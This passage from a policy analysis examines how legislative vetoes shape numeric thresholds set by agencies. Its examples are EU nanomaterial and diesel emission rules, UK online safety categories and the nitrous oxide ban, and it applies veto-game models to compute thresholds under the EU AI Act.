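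Experts never agreed on the percentage. In 2011 the Commission recommended a general definition with a threshold of 50%. When the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) collected views on the draft from member states and its own Scientific Committee, some suggested a lower figure for food, one as low as 0.15%. In a 2012 letter, quoted in FoodNavigator's *EU nanomaterial definition expected this autumn, says Commission* (2016), EFSA suggested considering a lower threshold for food, "e.g. 10%", because safety was uncertain at the time. The general definition allowed a threshold between 1% and 50% where health or other concerns justified one. The European Commission (2022) later deleted that option to make different laws more consistent.

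Parliament first objected in March 2014, by 402 votes to 258 with 14 abstentions. The Commission's definition included the 50% threshold, but Parltrack records the main complaint as the exemption of every food additive already on the EU's approved lists, so this vote should not be counted as a judgement on the threshold. The Commission had argued that a "nano" label might make shoppers think old additives were new. Members replied that additives were where nanomaterials turned up in food, and that the law required labels regardless of an additive's age.

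The European Commission's second attempt, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 14.3.2024 amending Regulation (EU) 2015/2283* (2024), dropped the exemption and kept the percentage. It also replaced "intentionally produced" with "manufactured", because food companies and inspectors disagreed about what counted as intentional. Parliament objected on 24 April 2024 by 388 votes to 188, about six weeks after the Commission adopted the act.

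This time the European Parliament's *Motion for a resolution on the Commission delegated regulation* (2024) made the number central to its objection, calling 50% arbitrary and regretting that it did not reflect scientific progress. It quoted the food safety authority's suggestion of 10% without mentioning that this came from a letter nearly twelve years old. It had more recent support from the French food safety agency ANSES, which said in 2023 that 50% had no sound scientific basis. The motion also noted that French inspectors already used a 10% cut-off, so measuring at that level was feasible.

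The Commission's reply reached Parliament in late August, four months after the vote. The European Commission's *Suite donnée à la résolution non législative du Parlement européen* (2024) argued that technical experts from all 27 member states had endorsed 50%. It said laboratories could routinely identify materials at that level, whereas tests at 10% were laborious and often ambiguous, and most member states lacked the capacity for them. This is consistent with the French experience, since one well-equipped inspectorate can carry out tests that many others cannot.

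In its reply, the Commission also disputed what the veto had achieved. Parliament had cited 37 nano-substances that ANSES listed in food. According to the Commission, all 37 contained more than 50% nanoparticles, so the new definition would have required labelling for all of them. They went unlabelled because manufacturers said they hadn't produced the nanoparticles intentionally, an excuse the new wording would have removed. If this is right, members who wanted more labels voted to keep a loophole. But the Commission was defending its own text, and Parliament had also cited tests suggesting that some iron oxide colouring falls below 50%.

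The Dutch public health institute, RIVM (2024), mostly sided with the Commission. It doubted that a 10% threshold would protect consumers better, because the food safety authority already checks substances with fewer than 50% nanoparticles, such as the white colouring titanium dioxide, for risks specific to their size. On this view, the threshold mainly affects the information on the packet. Shoppers may reasonably want that information anyway, and RIVM conceded that the 50% rule would have let a company leave an ingredient with 49% nanoparticles unlabelled.

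The old definition, which has no percentage, stayed in force. It allows a strict inspectorate such as the French one to keep using 10%, and other countries to do very little. The Commission said it would consider its next steps. Its food safety package of December 2025, described in its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), proposed amending ten regulations, but not the one that contains this definition.

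### Diesel cars: a multiple of the legal limit

Since 2007 an EU law has capped the nitrogen oxides a car may emit. For the newest class of diesels the limit was 80 milligrams per kilometre "in normal use", but manufacturers had to meet it only in a laboratory. On the road, many cars emitted several times as much. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted fitting cars with software to cheat the laboratory test. The Commission was already preparing a road test that would measure emissions with a portable device carried on the car.

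The device is less accurate than a laboratory, so the Commission proposed a "conformity factor", a multiplier for the limit. Out-Law News' *European Parliament adopts emission testing rules and rejects bid to veto plan* reported that the factor would be 2.1 for new models from September 2017 and for all new cars two years later. It would fall to 1.5 for new models by January 2020 and for all new cars by January 2021. A diesel could therefore emit 168 milligrams per kilometre at first and 120 later, while the limit in the parent law stayed at 80.

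A committee of national experts approved the factors in October 2015. WiredGov's *Parliament decides not to veto car emissions test update* (2016) reports that the Commission gave two reasons for the looser first stage: uncertainty in the measuring device, and technical limits on how quickly manufacturers could improve the diesels they were already making. The second reason is a decision, unrelated to measurement, to let cars pollute more for a few years because cleaning them up sooner would be difficult.

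Parliament's environment committee attacked that point. It proposed an objection under the older EU veto procedure, which allowed objections only on legal grounds, and argued that the factors amounted to a blanket exemption from limits the legislature had set. The European Parliament's *Emissions from light passenger and commercial vehicles (Euro 6)* summarises the committee's demand for a new draft by 1 April 2016, with a factor covering only the measuring device's possible error. The committee also noted that air pollution caused more than 430,000 premature deaths a year in the EU, and that the European Environment Agency attributed 75,000 to nitrogen dioxide. In the January debate, recorded by the European Parliament (2016), members contrasted these deaths with the limit of 80 milligrams.

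On 3 February 2016 the objection lost by 317 votes to 323, with 61 abstentions. A veto needed 376 votes, according to Air Quality News' *MEPs reject a move to veto the proposed RDE test procedure* (2016). The objectors were 59 short, so they would have had to win over nearly everyone who abstained.

Supporters of the plan did not defend 2.1 as a good number. Giovanni La Via, who chaired the environment committee, said real emissions were 400 to 500% above the limit, so even a loose road test would reduce them. Since the committee's vote, the Commission had offered a clause requiring a review of the factors and a proposal to reform how the EU approves new cars, and La Via welcomed both. A veto would have left the EU with no binding limit on road emissions until the Commission produced another draft.

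Paris, Brussels and Madrid then went to court, since they had to meet EU air quality standards in streets full of these cars. In December 2018 the General Court sided with them, accepting the legal argument that the environment committee had made without success in Parliament. It held that the emission limit was an essential element of the parent law and that the Commission had no power to relax it with a multiplier.

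Germany, Hungary and the Commission appealed, and in January 2022 the Court of Justice overturned the judgment because the rule did not affect the cities directly enough for them to sue. The Court of Justice did not decide whether the Commission had exceeded its power. The factors applied throughout because the General Court had delayed the effect of its ruling and the appeal then suspended the ruling.

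Meanwhile the Commission had asked Parliament and the Council to put the factors into an ordinary law, which let members amend them. The transport committee voted 38 to 7 in February 2020 to keep 2.1 until that year and 1.43 afterwards, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament Committee on Transport in favour of maintaining vehicle emission conformity*. In September the full Parliament went further and adopted amendments that would have phased the factor out, by 485 votes to 169 with 42 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Real Driving Emissions (RDE)* (2020). The campaign group Transport & Environment reported in *European Parliament votes to end dirty diesel’s licence to pollute* that 87% of 307 road tests of the most recent diesels had come in under 80 milligrams. Those engines were newer than the ones on sale in 2016, so the tests don't show whether manufacturers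 could have complied earlier.

The proposal had not become law when the Court of Justice ruled, and the ruling removed the urgency. The Commission had cut the second factor to 1.43 in 2018, and in 2023 it adopted a factor of 1.1 for new models, close to what the environment committee had asked for in 2016.

### Online platforms: counting users

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 places basic duties on nearly every website where users can post, and extra duties on services in "Category 1". Category 1 services must, for example, offer adults a way to verify their identity and a way to filter out users who haven't verified theirs. A minister sets the thresholds for Category 1 by regulations, after advice from the regulator Ofcom, and must publish the reasons for any departure from that advice.

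Parliament had already argued over the kind of threshold while the Act was still a bill. The draft required Category 1 conditions to combine a site's number of users with its features. Baroness Morgan of Cotes, a Conservative peer, won a change that let a minister use either one alone, so that the conditions could reach small sites that do serious harm, such as forums that encourage suicide.

Ofcom's advice, published in March 2024, kept user numbers in both of its proposed tests for Category 1. A service would qualify if it had more than 34 million UK users, about half the population, and used a system that recommends content. A service with more than 7 million users would qualify if it also let people forward or reshare others' posts. Ofcom based its reasoning on a clause requiring the minister to consider how easily, quickly and widely content spreads, and posts on a small forum reach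 few people even if the forum is dangerous.

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, accepted the advice in December 2024 and laid draft regulations that needed the approval of both Houses. In the Lords debate of February 2025, critics said the government had ignored the change peers had fought for. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, moved a non-binding amendment regretting that the regulations left out small, high-risk platforms. Baroness Jones of Whitchurch replied for the government that small sites still had duties on illegal content and on protecting children, and that the Act required ministers to consider how widely content spreads. Both Houses approved the regulations, and Ofcom's figures became law unchanged.

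The critics in the Lords wanted a different measure, and approving or rejecting the draft could not give them one. Neither side was really disputing the figures of 7 million and 34 million, and a threshold of 5 million would also have missed the suicide forums. Peers had won ministers the right to ignore size, but had not required them to do so.

The same thresholds might also have covered Wikipedia, which few members had in mind. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, challenged the regulations because Wikipedia has far more than 7 million UK users and some of its tools might count as recommending or resharing content. Volunteers write the encyclopedia, often under pseudonyms, and the foundation argued that if verified users could shut out unverified ones, vandals might block the volunteers who correct their edits. The foundation said it could stay under the threshold only by cutting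 Wikipedia's UK audience by about three-quarters.

Mr Justice Johnson dismissed the claim in the High Court in August 2025, holding that the minister had been entitled to follow Ofcom's advice, so the 7 million threshold remained in place. But he warned that the ruling did not permit Ofcom and the minister to run the system in a way that seriously impeded Wikipedia. He said that if Ofcom placed the site in Category 1 and it could not operate under the duties, the minister might have to amend the regulations or exempt the site.

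### Nitrous oxide: harmful enough to ban

Nitrous oxide is an anaesthetic, a propellant for whipped cream and a recreational drug. Heavy use disables vitamin B12 in the body and can damage the nerves, sometimes permanently. Before 2023, British law already banned selling it for its effects on the mind but allowed people to possess it.

The Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 lets the government add a substance to its list of controlled drugs by an order that both Houses must approve. Ministers must first consult the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, a body of scientists, doctors and others, but need not follow its advice. The council considers whether misuse does enough harm to constitute a social problem, and then whether the penalties would be proportionate. No set dose or number of users triggers control.

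In March 2023 the council advised against control. It accepted that heavy users were coming to harm, but thought the harm did not justify the offences and sentences that control would bring. It also worried about the burden on hospitals, caterers and other legitimate users. Instead it recommended better enforcement against sellers and measures such as limits on canister size and clearer health warnings. Official survey figures suggested that use was falling. In England and Wales, 8.7% of people aged 16 to 24 reported taking the drug in the year to March 2020, and 3.9% in the year to June 2022.

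The government announced a ban three weeks later, as part of a plan against antisocial behaviour. Ministers gave more weight to canisters littering parks, to residents who felt intimidated by groups using the drug, and to the message a ban would send to young people than to the medical evidence. They did not claim that the council had misread that evidence. Opponents replied that a criminal record could hurt a teenager more than the gas would, and that Parliament had created the council to prevent decisions of this kind. Labour supported the ban, so it was very likely to pass.

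Both Houses approved the order that autumn, and nitrous oxide became a Class C drug on 8 November 2023. Possessing it for its effects on the mind now carries up to two years in prison, and supplying it up to 14. The approval requirement gave opponents a debate, but Parliament's vote helped the minister overrule the council's advice. MPs could not adopt the council's suggestion about canister sizes because they could only accept or reject the ban.

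### What the legislators disagreed about

The clearest disputes about facts came from the EU. Someone can measure whether an additive contains more than 50% nanoparticles, whether a laboratory can reliably detect 10%, and how far a portable device misreads exhaust gas. Members usually handled these questions by quoting an expert who agreed with them. If they had tested the Commission's claim about the 37 substances before the deadline, some votes in 2024 might have changed. The later cut in the diesel factor to 1.1 suggests that 1.5 had allowed much more for error than a mature road test needed, although better devices may explain some of the difference.

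Every case except perhaps payment apps involved a dispute about acceptable risk. One was over how much extra pollution to tolerate while manufacturers redesign their engines. Another was over whether regulation should focus more on a suicide forum with a few thousand users or a mild nuisance that reaches 34 million. Laboratory tests cannot settle such questions, and the experts were making these choices too. The advisory council's objection to disproportionate sentences was a judgement about punishment as well as medicine, and Ofcom's preference for reach over severity followed a priority written into the Act.

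These two kinds of argument often appeared together. The Commission cited both a measurement problem and an industrial one in the same sentence to defend the diesel factors. Parliament called the 50% threshold unscientific while also appealing to the precautionary principle, which allows regulators to act before the science is certain. An objector has an incentive to present a preference as a technical error, because it is easier to accuse an agency of bad science than of having different priorities. In the diesel case, the older veto procedure added a legal incentive, since members could not object simply because they wanted cleaner air.

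The dispute over payment apps was mainly about whether to regulate them at all. Hill's complaint about size would have applied equally to a threshold of 50 million or 500 million, so the agency gained nothing with the majority in Congress by raising its threshold tenfold. The nitrous oxide debate raised the same question, but there ministers wanted more control than the experts did. Wikimedia's case was narrower because the foundation accepted that large social networks needed regulation but objected to being treated as one.

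Each of the two successful vetoes left either a rule without a number or no rule at all, so the objectors did not get the number they preferred. Only the diesel factor moved towards their position. They had failed to veto it, and the change took seven years.

### The limits of five chosen cases

These cases are unusual because legislators noticed them, so we can't infer from them how often legislators overrule experts or how they treat an ordinary technical update. A sample of unchallenged thresholds would probably be much less interesting, and might include some set at worse levels.

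The cases also cannot isolate the effect of a procedure. The American veto succeeded when one party held both chambers and the presidency, the British approvals came when the main parties largely agreed or the government had a large Commons majority, and the European votes crossed party lines. Some results would change if the same members used a different procedure, but five cases with different subjects, parties and stakes are not enough to identify which. Speeches are also an imperfect guide to motives. Waters called the payment apps resolution a gift to technology billionaires, Hill called it a defence of Congress's authority, and the vote count is consistent with either account.

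The nitrous oxide order shows that requiring a vote does not necessarily protect expert advice from ministers, and the nanomaterials veto shows that rejecting a lenient threshold does not necessarily produce a stricter one.

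## How a veto shapes a threshold even when it is not used

The European Parliament stops about 1% of delegated acts, and British MPs reject instruments far less often than that. These low rates could mean that legislators have little control over the numbers agencies set. The voting record would look the same if agencies instead found out beforehand what legislators would tolerate and chose a number within that range, so that nobody had to vote.

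*The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy*, a 1982 article in *Regulation* about the US Federal Trade Commission, argues that Congress can influence agencies without holding hearings or announcing policies. It reasons that if agencies already do what Congress wants, giving Congress more tools would change little and might make things worse. *The Political Economy of Law*, by McNollgast (Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast), describes the mechanism behind this influence as a "law of anticipated reactions". Officials know that Congress can cut their budget, summon them to endless hearings or overturn their rules, so they avoid decisions that would provoke it.

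### Why the fallback matters

The basic model comes from local school budgets. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied an official who wants to spend as much as possible and proposes a budget that residents can only accept or reject. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level that the law fixes in advance.

Suppose the deciding voter would like to spend $10 million, and the fallback is $6 million. If this voter dislikes overspending and underspending equally, they prefer any budget between $6 million and $14 million to the fallback, so the official asks for just under $14 million. If the fallback is $9 million, the official can get no more than $11 million. A higher fallback leads to a lower budget, as long as the fallback is below what the voter wants.

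Before 1987, an Oregon school district that lost its budget vote often had to fall back on very little money or none. From 1987 to 1990, the fallback was at least the previous year's spending. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter* that this change sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the alternative. This is good evidence for the model, because the state changed the fallback but left officials in charge of the proposal.

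An agency that proposes a threshold is in much the same position as the school official, because legislators compare its number with whatever would apply if they rejected it.

### A worked example

Suppose the current threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute and an agency wants to lower it. The exponent is easier to work with, so 26 will mean 10²⁶. A difference of 1 is then a factor of ten, and 0.3 is about a factor of two. The agency's ideal is 24.8, and everyone prefers whichever of two thresholds is closer to their own ideal.

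| Actor | Ideal | Distance from 24.8 | Distance from 26 | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 24.8 | 0 | 1.2 | 24.8 |
| President | 25.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 24.8 |
| First chamber | 25.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 26 |
| Second chamber | 26.2 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 26 |

Under a US-style disapproval veto, the agency adopts 24.8 and both chambers vote to cancel it, but the president prefers 24.8 to 26 and refuses to sign. Unless two-thirds of each chamber vote to override, 24.8 stands. If the new threshold instead needs the approval of both chambers, they refuse and the threshold stays at 26. A smaller reduction would also fail, because the second chamber would like a threshold above 26 and rejects any reduction. With everyone's preferences unchanged, the two veto rules produce thresholds 1.2 apart, a factor of about 16 in compute.

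McNollgast explains the US result by noting that an agency needs to satisfy only one "veto player", someone who can block a change in the law. McNollgast had already made this point in 1989, and John Ferejohn and Charles Shipan made it in 1990.

In McNollgast's version, Congress can also respond with an ordinary law that sets its own number. If the agency chose 24.8, Congress could pass a law setting the threshold just below 25.2, and the president would sign it because it is slightly closer to his ideal of 25.0. An agency that foresaw this would choose 25.0, because the president would then veto any change. Under the Congressional Review Act, Congress cannot propose its own number, so the president can choose only between 24.8 and 26. In practice, an ordinary law usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, so an agency may not worry much about one.

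In an EU-style veto, Parliament takes the place of the first chamber, the Council the second, and the Commission the agency. There is no president, and either Parliament or the Council can block the act alone. Parliament objects to 24.8 and the Council objects to any reduction, so the threshold stays at 26. Here the veto is as strict as an approval requirement, even though the act would take effect if neither body acted, whereas under an approval requirement it would fail.

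Now suppose that only Parliament has a veto. It prefers 26 to 24.8 but would rather have anything between 25.2 and 26 than keep the current threshold. The Commission therefore adopts 25.2, or slightly more, and Parliament has no reason to object. The threshold ends up about 2.5 times as high as the Commission wanted. A count of successful vetoes would be zero both here and in the US case, even though Parliament's veto changed the threshold a lot and Congress's didn't change it at all.

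Suppose a British minister wants a threshold of 24.8 and the median MP wants 25.6. If the minister controls the majority party's votes, 24.8 survives both the negative and the affirmative procedure, provided peers keep to their convention of restraint. Peers with an ideal of 26.2 could keep the threshold at 26 on their own if they abandoned that convention. MPs' preferences would matter mainly before the minister laid the instrument. If enough MPs threatened to rebel, they could persuade the minister to settle for 25.2, and the public might not learn the reason.

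The fallback can change these results. Suppose the country has no threshold yet, which for developers is like having one so high that nobody reaches it, say 28. The second chamber's preferred threshold is 1.4 away from 24.8 and 1.8 away from 28, so it now accepts 24.8, as the first chamber does. Legislators who would refuse to lower a threshold from 26 to 24.8 would approve 24.8 as the first threshold, even under an approval requirement. A legislature that cares about the number should therefore examine an agency's first proposal especially closely.

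### What changes when the assumptions fail

Romer and Rosenthal assumed a single vote, with full turnout and no uncertainty about what voters wanted. The example above shares those assumptions. It also treats each chamber as one person, and assumes that members consider only the threshold when they vote and that holding a vote takes no time or effort.

Requiring a high majority for a disapproval veto makes it easier for an agency to lower the threshold. The Council can object only if 72% of governments agree, so the deciding government has a lower ideal threshold than the median government. If that ideal is 25.8, the Council will let through 25.6 or higher. Parliament still accepts 25.2 or higher, so the Commission can adopt 25.6 without either vetoing it. Under an approval requirement, a high majority has the opposite effect because it makes it easier for doubtful members to keep the threshold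 at 26.

Absent members have a similar effect in the European Parliament. An objection needs the votes of 361 of its 720 members, which is about 56% of those present if one in ten is absent. The objectors would then have to win over members who are less opposed to a low threshold. If the deciding member's ideal fell from 25.6 to 25.4, Parliament would no longer block a threshold of 24.8, because 24.8 and 26 are equally far from 25.4. In a vote that counts only the members present, absences matter only if one side has more of them.

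Poor information explains why vetoes happen. If everyone knew everyone else's preferred threshold, an agency would never propose one that legislators would cancel, as long as some compromise was possible. In practice, the agency has to guess what they will accept. *A signaling theory of congressional oversight* models hearings as a way for a committee to show how willing it is to make the effort to overrule an agency. Even the offer that is best for the agency on average is sometimes vetoed. The reissue bar gives a US agency a reason to leave a safety margin, since a wrong guess may permanently prevent it from regulating the subject. The Commission can take more risks because it can try again after an objection.

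Legislators may also care more about mistakes in one direction. For the first chamber, 24.8 is 0.8 too strict and 26 is 0.4 too lenient. If its members think that missing a dangerous model is twice as bad as regulating a harmless one, they will be indifferent between the two thresholds and may not veto 24.8.

Members often vote on more than the number. In the US, members must cancel a whole rule to remove its threshold, so the first chamber might tolerate a threshold of 24.8 to save reporting duties it likes, or reject one of 25.6 because it hates the audits. Some members don't want regulation, like the majority that cancelled the payment apps rule even though the agency had raised its threshold tenfold.

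### Who tells legislators about a bad number

Legislators can't object to a threshold they haven't heard of, and an agency has little reason to fear legislators who aren't watching it. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished between "police patrols", in which members search agencies for problems, and "fire alarms", in which they wait for somebody to complain. Members have good reasons to prefer alarms, because alarms save time and whoever complained will be grateful if the member fixes the problem. A member on patrol may spend weeks finding a fault that no voter cares about.

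McNollgast adds the cost of complaining to the model. Suppose an association of AI developers is happy with a threshold of 26, and a campaign to alert Congress would cost it as much as a reduction of 0.3. The agency can lower the threshold to 25.7, which halves the permitted compute, before a complaint becomes worthwhile. If the agency judges this limit correctly, the possibility of a complaint restrains it even though the association never complains. This takes little effort from legislators, but it makes their influence even harder to see.

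Administrative procedure helps such complaints arrive in time. Under US law, agencies must generally announce that they are considering a rule, invite comments and explain how the evidence supports their decision. McNollgast argues that this stops an agency from surprising Congress with a finished policy that already has organised supporters. It also lets members see who is willing to spend money opposing a proposed threshold. In *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy*, McCubbins, Noll and colleagues (1989) treat procedures as an agreement that legislators and the president make in advance to limit later opportunism. On this account, Congress may have more control when it writes the procedure than when it votes on a particular threshold.

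The weakness of fire alarms is that small groups with a lot at stake, and groups that are already organised, are much better placed to raise them. A company that a lower compute threshold would cover knows this and can hire lobbyists. People whom an unregulated model might harm in three years' time don't know who they are, so someone else has to complain for them, as the French food safety agency did when it criticised the nanomaterials threshold. Without such a body, legislators will probably hear more about thresholds that are too strict than about ones that are too lenient.

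### What delay does to a compute threshold

If better algorithms and data make compute three times as effective each year, a model of the same ability needs only a third as much compute a year later. A threshold meant to cover models of that ability must then fall by 0.48 (the base-10 logarithm of 3) each year on the scale used above.

Tripling is a cautious estimate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold a year, based on a 2024 study. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an analysis of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, in which the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, or about 2.7-fold a year (95% interval roughly 1.8 to 6.3). *The Price of Progress* (2025) also finds about threefold, but it measures the falling cost of running open models, after adjusting for cheaper hardware.

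Higher estimates are common. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold a year when training done after a model's initial training is included, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Epoch AI warns that the data are thin and that many developers don't publish how much compute they use. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, quotes estimates from threefold to sixtyfold.

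The rate may also depend on the size of the model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more as compute grows. One was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of language model, to transformers. According to Epoch AI, transformers were 6.3 times as efficient as LSTMs at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If the pattern holds, a developer with little compute gains less from new methods than the average rate suggests. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, far below any legal threshold for general-purpose models.

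The table shows how much a threshold drifts during the wait. A factor of 1.20 means that a developer just under the threshold at the end of the wait can train a model that would have needed 20% more compute at the start.

| Wait | Drift if compute triples in value each year | Factor | Factor at tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 days | 0.05 | 1.13 | 1.29 |
| 60 days | 0.08 | 1.20 | 1.46 |
| Six months | 0.24 | 1.73 | 3.16 |
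| One year | 0.48 | 3.00 | 10.00 |

These are calendar days. The periods in British and American law don't count certain breaks, so they can last much longer. But a wait of 60 days shifts the threshold by only about a fifteenth of the distance between 26 and 24.8. An agency that knows how long the wait will be can allow for it by proposing a slightly lower number. Many British instruments and minor US rules take effect while legislators are still deciding, so the review period causes no drift in those cases.

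Deadlock lets a threshold drift much further. At threefold a year, the drift reaches 1.2 orders of magnitude in about two and a half years. After the European Parliament first rejected a definition of nanomaterials in food, ten years passed before the Commission adopted another. A similar delay for a compute threshold would matter far more than whether the law allowed 40 or 60 days for objections. The twice-yearly reviews that Erben and colleagues recommend would keep the drift to about 0.24 orders of magnitude, provided each review led to a change.

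A threshold can drift without anyone proposing a change, so legislators have no rule to veto and there is no announcement to prompt a complaint. A veto doesn't help a legislator who thinks an agency should have lowered its threshold a year ago.

Drift can eventually break the deadlock in the worked example, though. Suppose everyone still wants to regulate the same level of ability, so every ideal falls by 0.48 a year while the legal threshold stays at 26. After about five months, the second chamber's ideal drops below 26 and the chamber starts to accept small reductions. After a year its ideal is 25.72, and both chambers would approve anything down to about 25.44. The approval requirement would have delayed the change and made it smaller.

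The deadlock could instead get worse if the actors disagree about what the threshold is for. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated in November 2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows fivefold a year, or 0.7 on this scale. Members who want to regulate only the largest developers would therefore raise the threshold by about 0.7 a year, while members concerned with a fixed level of ability would lower it by 0.48. Two members who agreed on a threshold of 26 this year would be a factor of 15 apart next year. An agency trying to anticipate a veto would need to know which of these aims the deciding members had, which they may never have stated.

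### Evidence that agencies plan around vetoes

The clearest evidence comes from the end of the Biden administration. According to The Regulatory Review, officials finished some rules early in 2024 to keep them out of the lookback period, including limits on greenhouse gases from vehicles and power plants. Before deciding whether a later rule should go ahead, the White House review office that Revesz ran considered how likely Congress was to disapprove it.

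More than 100 major rules without court-approved deadlines still came out during that period. Congress disapproved only two of these, the methane charge and a rule that limited polluting sites' ability to move into a less strictly regulated category. Rules on lead dust in homes and on replacing lead water pipes survived.

In the terms of the worked example, the administration was choosing which president would decide on a disapproval. Suppose the next president's ideal is 25.8 and the two chambers stay the same. An agency that issues its rule early can set the threshold at 24.8. If it misses the date, the new president and both chambers would agree to cancel 24.8, and the agency would have to move to 25.2 to keep the first chamber's support. The agency therefore has reason to rush, because being late would raise its threshold by a factor of 2.5 in compute.

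But the two disapprovals out of more than 100 are weak evidence of whether agencies changed the content of their rules. The White House had already screened for rules that Congress was likely to cancel. Congress also had limited time, and some of the surviving rules may have been popular with both parties.

Rules whose timing the White House could not control did worse. Of the 13 rules that Congress cancelled in the ordinary way in 2025, five had come out late because of court deadlines, after campaign groups sued to force agencies to act. Most of the others had not gone through the White House review. This fits the idea that timing protected rules, but a proper comparison would also count how many such rules survived.

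European evidence is more about content but harder to check. Kaeding's *Meat Glue, Body Scanners and Eco-design of Household Lamps* found very few vetoes between June 2006 and April 2014, and concluded that the power appeared to strengthen individual members and committees in negotiations with the Commission. In the dispute over diesel emissions, for example, the threat of a veto led the Commission to make a promise about the future before the plenary vote, but the first-stage factor stayed at 2.1.

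Kaeding and Stack attribute the rarity of vetoes to the Commission's dislike of public conflict and the effort an objection takes. These two reasons have opposite implications for how much control the veto gives legislators. A Commission that fears conflict will make concessions, but it has less reason to make them if it knows that members can rarely assemble a majority.

A better test would compare draft thresholds with final ones to see whether agencies change them more when hostile legislators gain the power to object. Researchers would also have to separate the effect of legislators from the effects of industry comments and new technical evidence, which often arrive at the same time. Much of the bargaining happens off the record. Kaeding and Stack leave open whether such bargaining makes the Commission more accountable or helps interest groups win concessions by lobbying members in private.

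## Who may change the thresholds in AI laws and bills

The EU's AI Act gives the Commission the power and the duty to update its compute threshold, but Parliament or the Council can veto a change. The Commission does not seem to have proposed one yet, so the veto has not been used. One American bill would require an act of Congress for any new definition, while another would let an official raise the threshold but never lower it.

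### The European presumption

The AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They must test these models, including by attacking them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Capabilities are hard to measure, so *Article 51* presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has them.

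A developer can dispute the presumption. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that a model will cross it. They may argue in the notification that the model is less capable than the figure suggests. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when it tells the developer of its decision. If it disagrees, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

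The Commission can therefore exempt a model above the threshold, or add one below it, without changing the number. These are decisions about individual models, not delegated acts, so Parliament and the Council can't object to them. Erben and colleagues see the power to designate models as a reason the threshold needn't be perfect. This power also means that legislators who watch only the threshold may miss some decisions about who is regulated.

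Under Article 51, the Commission must amend the thresholds by delegated act "when necessary" to keep them in line with the state of the art. The article mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. But it sets no deadline, and the Commission is the first to judge whether an update is necessary.

Better algorithms would normally justify a lower threshold, but the Act measures high-impact capabilities against the most advanced models, which suggests that the threshold should rise with the largest training runs. If it had grown with those runs since negotiators chose it in December 2023, at Epoch AI's estimate of 4.6-fold a year, it would now be close to 10²⁷. If it had instead followed a fixed level of ability, and better algorithms had tripled the value of compute each year, it would have fallen to about 4 × 10²³.

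The European Commission has said that it could change the threshold's value, add other thresholds, or both. Article 51 also lets it amend thresholds in the article's first paragraph, which is odd because that paragraph contains no number, only the test of high-impact capabilities. If the Commission rewrote that test, an opponent could argue in court that it had changed an essential element of the law.

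### How long each step takes

The Commission has this power for five years from 1 August 2024. It must report on the power at least nine months before the five years end, by about the start of November 2028. The power then renews for another five years unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal at least three months before the end, by about the start of May 2029. Each act the Commission adopts under the power also takes effect if neither Parliament nor the Council objects.

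Either body can also extend the three-month objection period for a delegated act by another three months.

These periods fit badly with the twice-yearly reviews that Erben and colleagues recommend. If either body used the extension, the objection period for one update would last until the next review, and the Commission also spends weeks beforehand consulting national experts and the public. Erben and colleagues also want each new threshold to allow for growth before the next review. They expect the compute used in the largest training runs to roughly double in six months, so a threshold that was right on the day the Commission adopted it could be half the intended level by the time it took effect.

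They also suggest a formula that ties the threshold to the largest known training runs. If a delegated act could introduce such a formula, Parliament and the Council could object to it once, but not to the thresholds it later produced. Revoking the Commission's power wouldn't stop the formula either, because existing delegated acts would stay in force.

### Why the number has not moved

The Commission has acknowledged the problem since early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention with a model that it said had cost far less to develop than its rivals. In Out-Law's *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that many models had probably passed the threshold and that DeepSeek had shown developers could reach frontier capabilities with less compute. He said the threshold should change over time and that the Commission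 should supplement it with capability benchmarks. The Commission neither raised nor lowered the threshold, perhaps partly because the first development was a reason to raise it and the second a reason to lower it.

Governments mostly pressed for a higher threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted this to ease the burden on their own companies. heise online's *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules* describes a German proposal to revise the criteria for systemic risk. Experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief governments on 18 September 2025, but Bertuzzi (2025) later reported that the meeting had moved to 24 October.

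That October the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, published the study by Erben and colleagues, one of six studies on general-purpose models that it had commissioned from outside experts. They favoured a threshold of 10²⁶ partly because they doubted that older models above 10²⁵ posed systemic risks, and they treated lowering the threshold as a last resort. Abilities that once needed frontier levels of compute will spread to smaller models, but a threshold low enough to cover those models would also cover many old ones.

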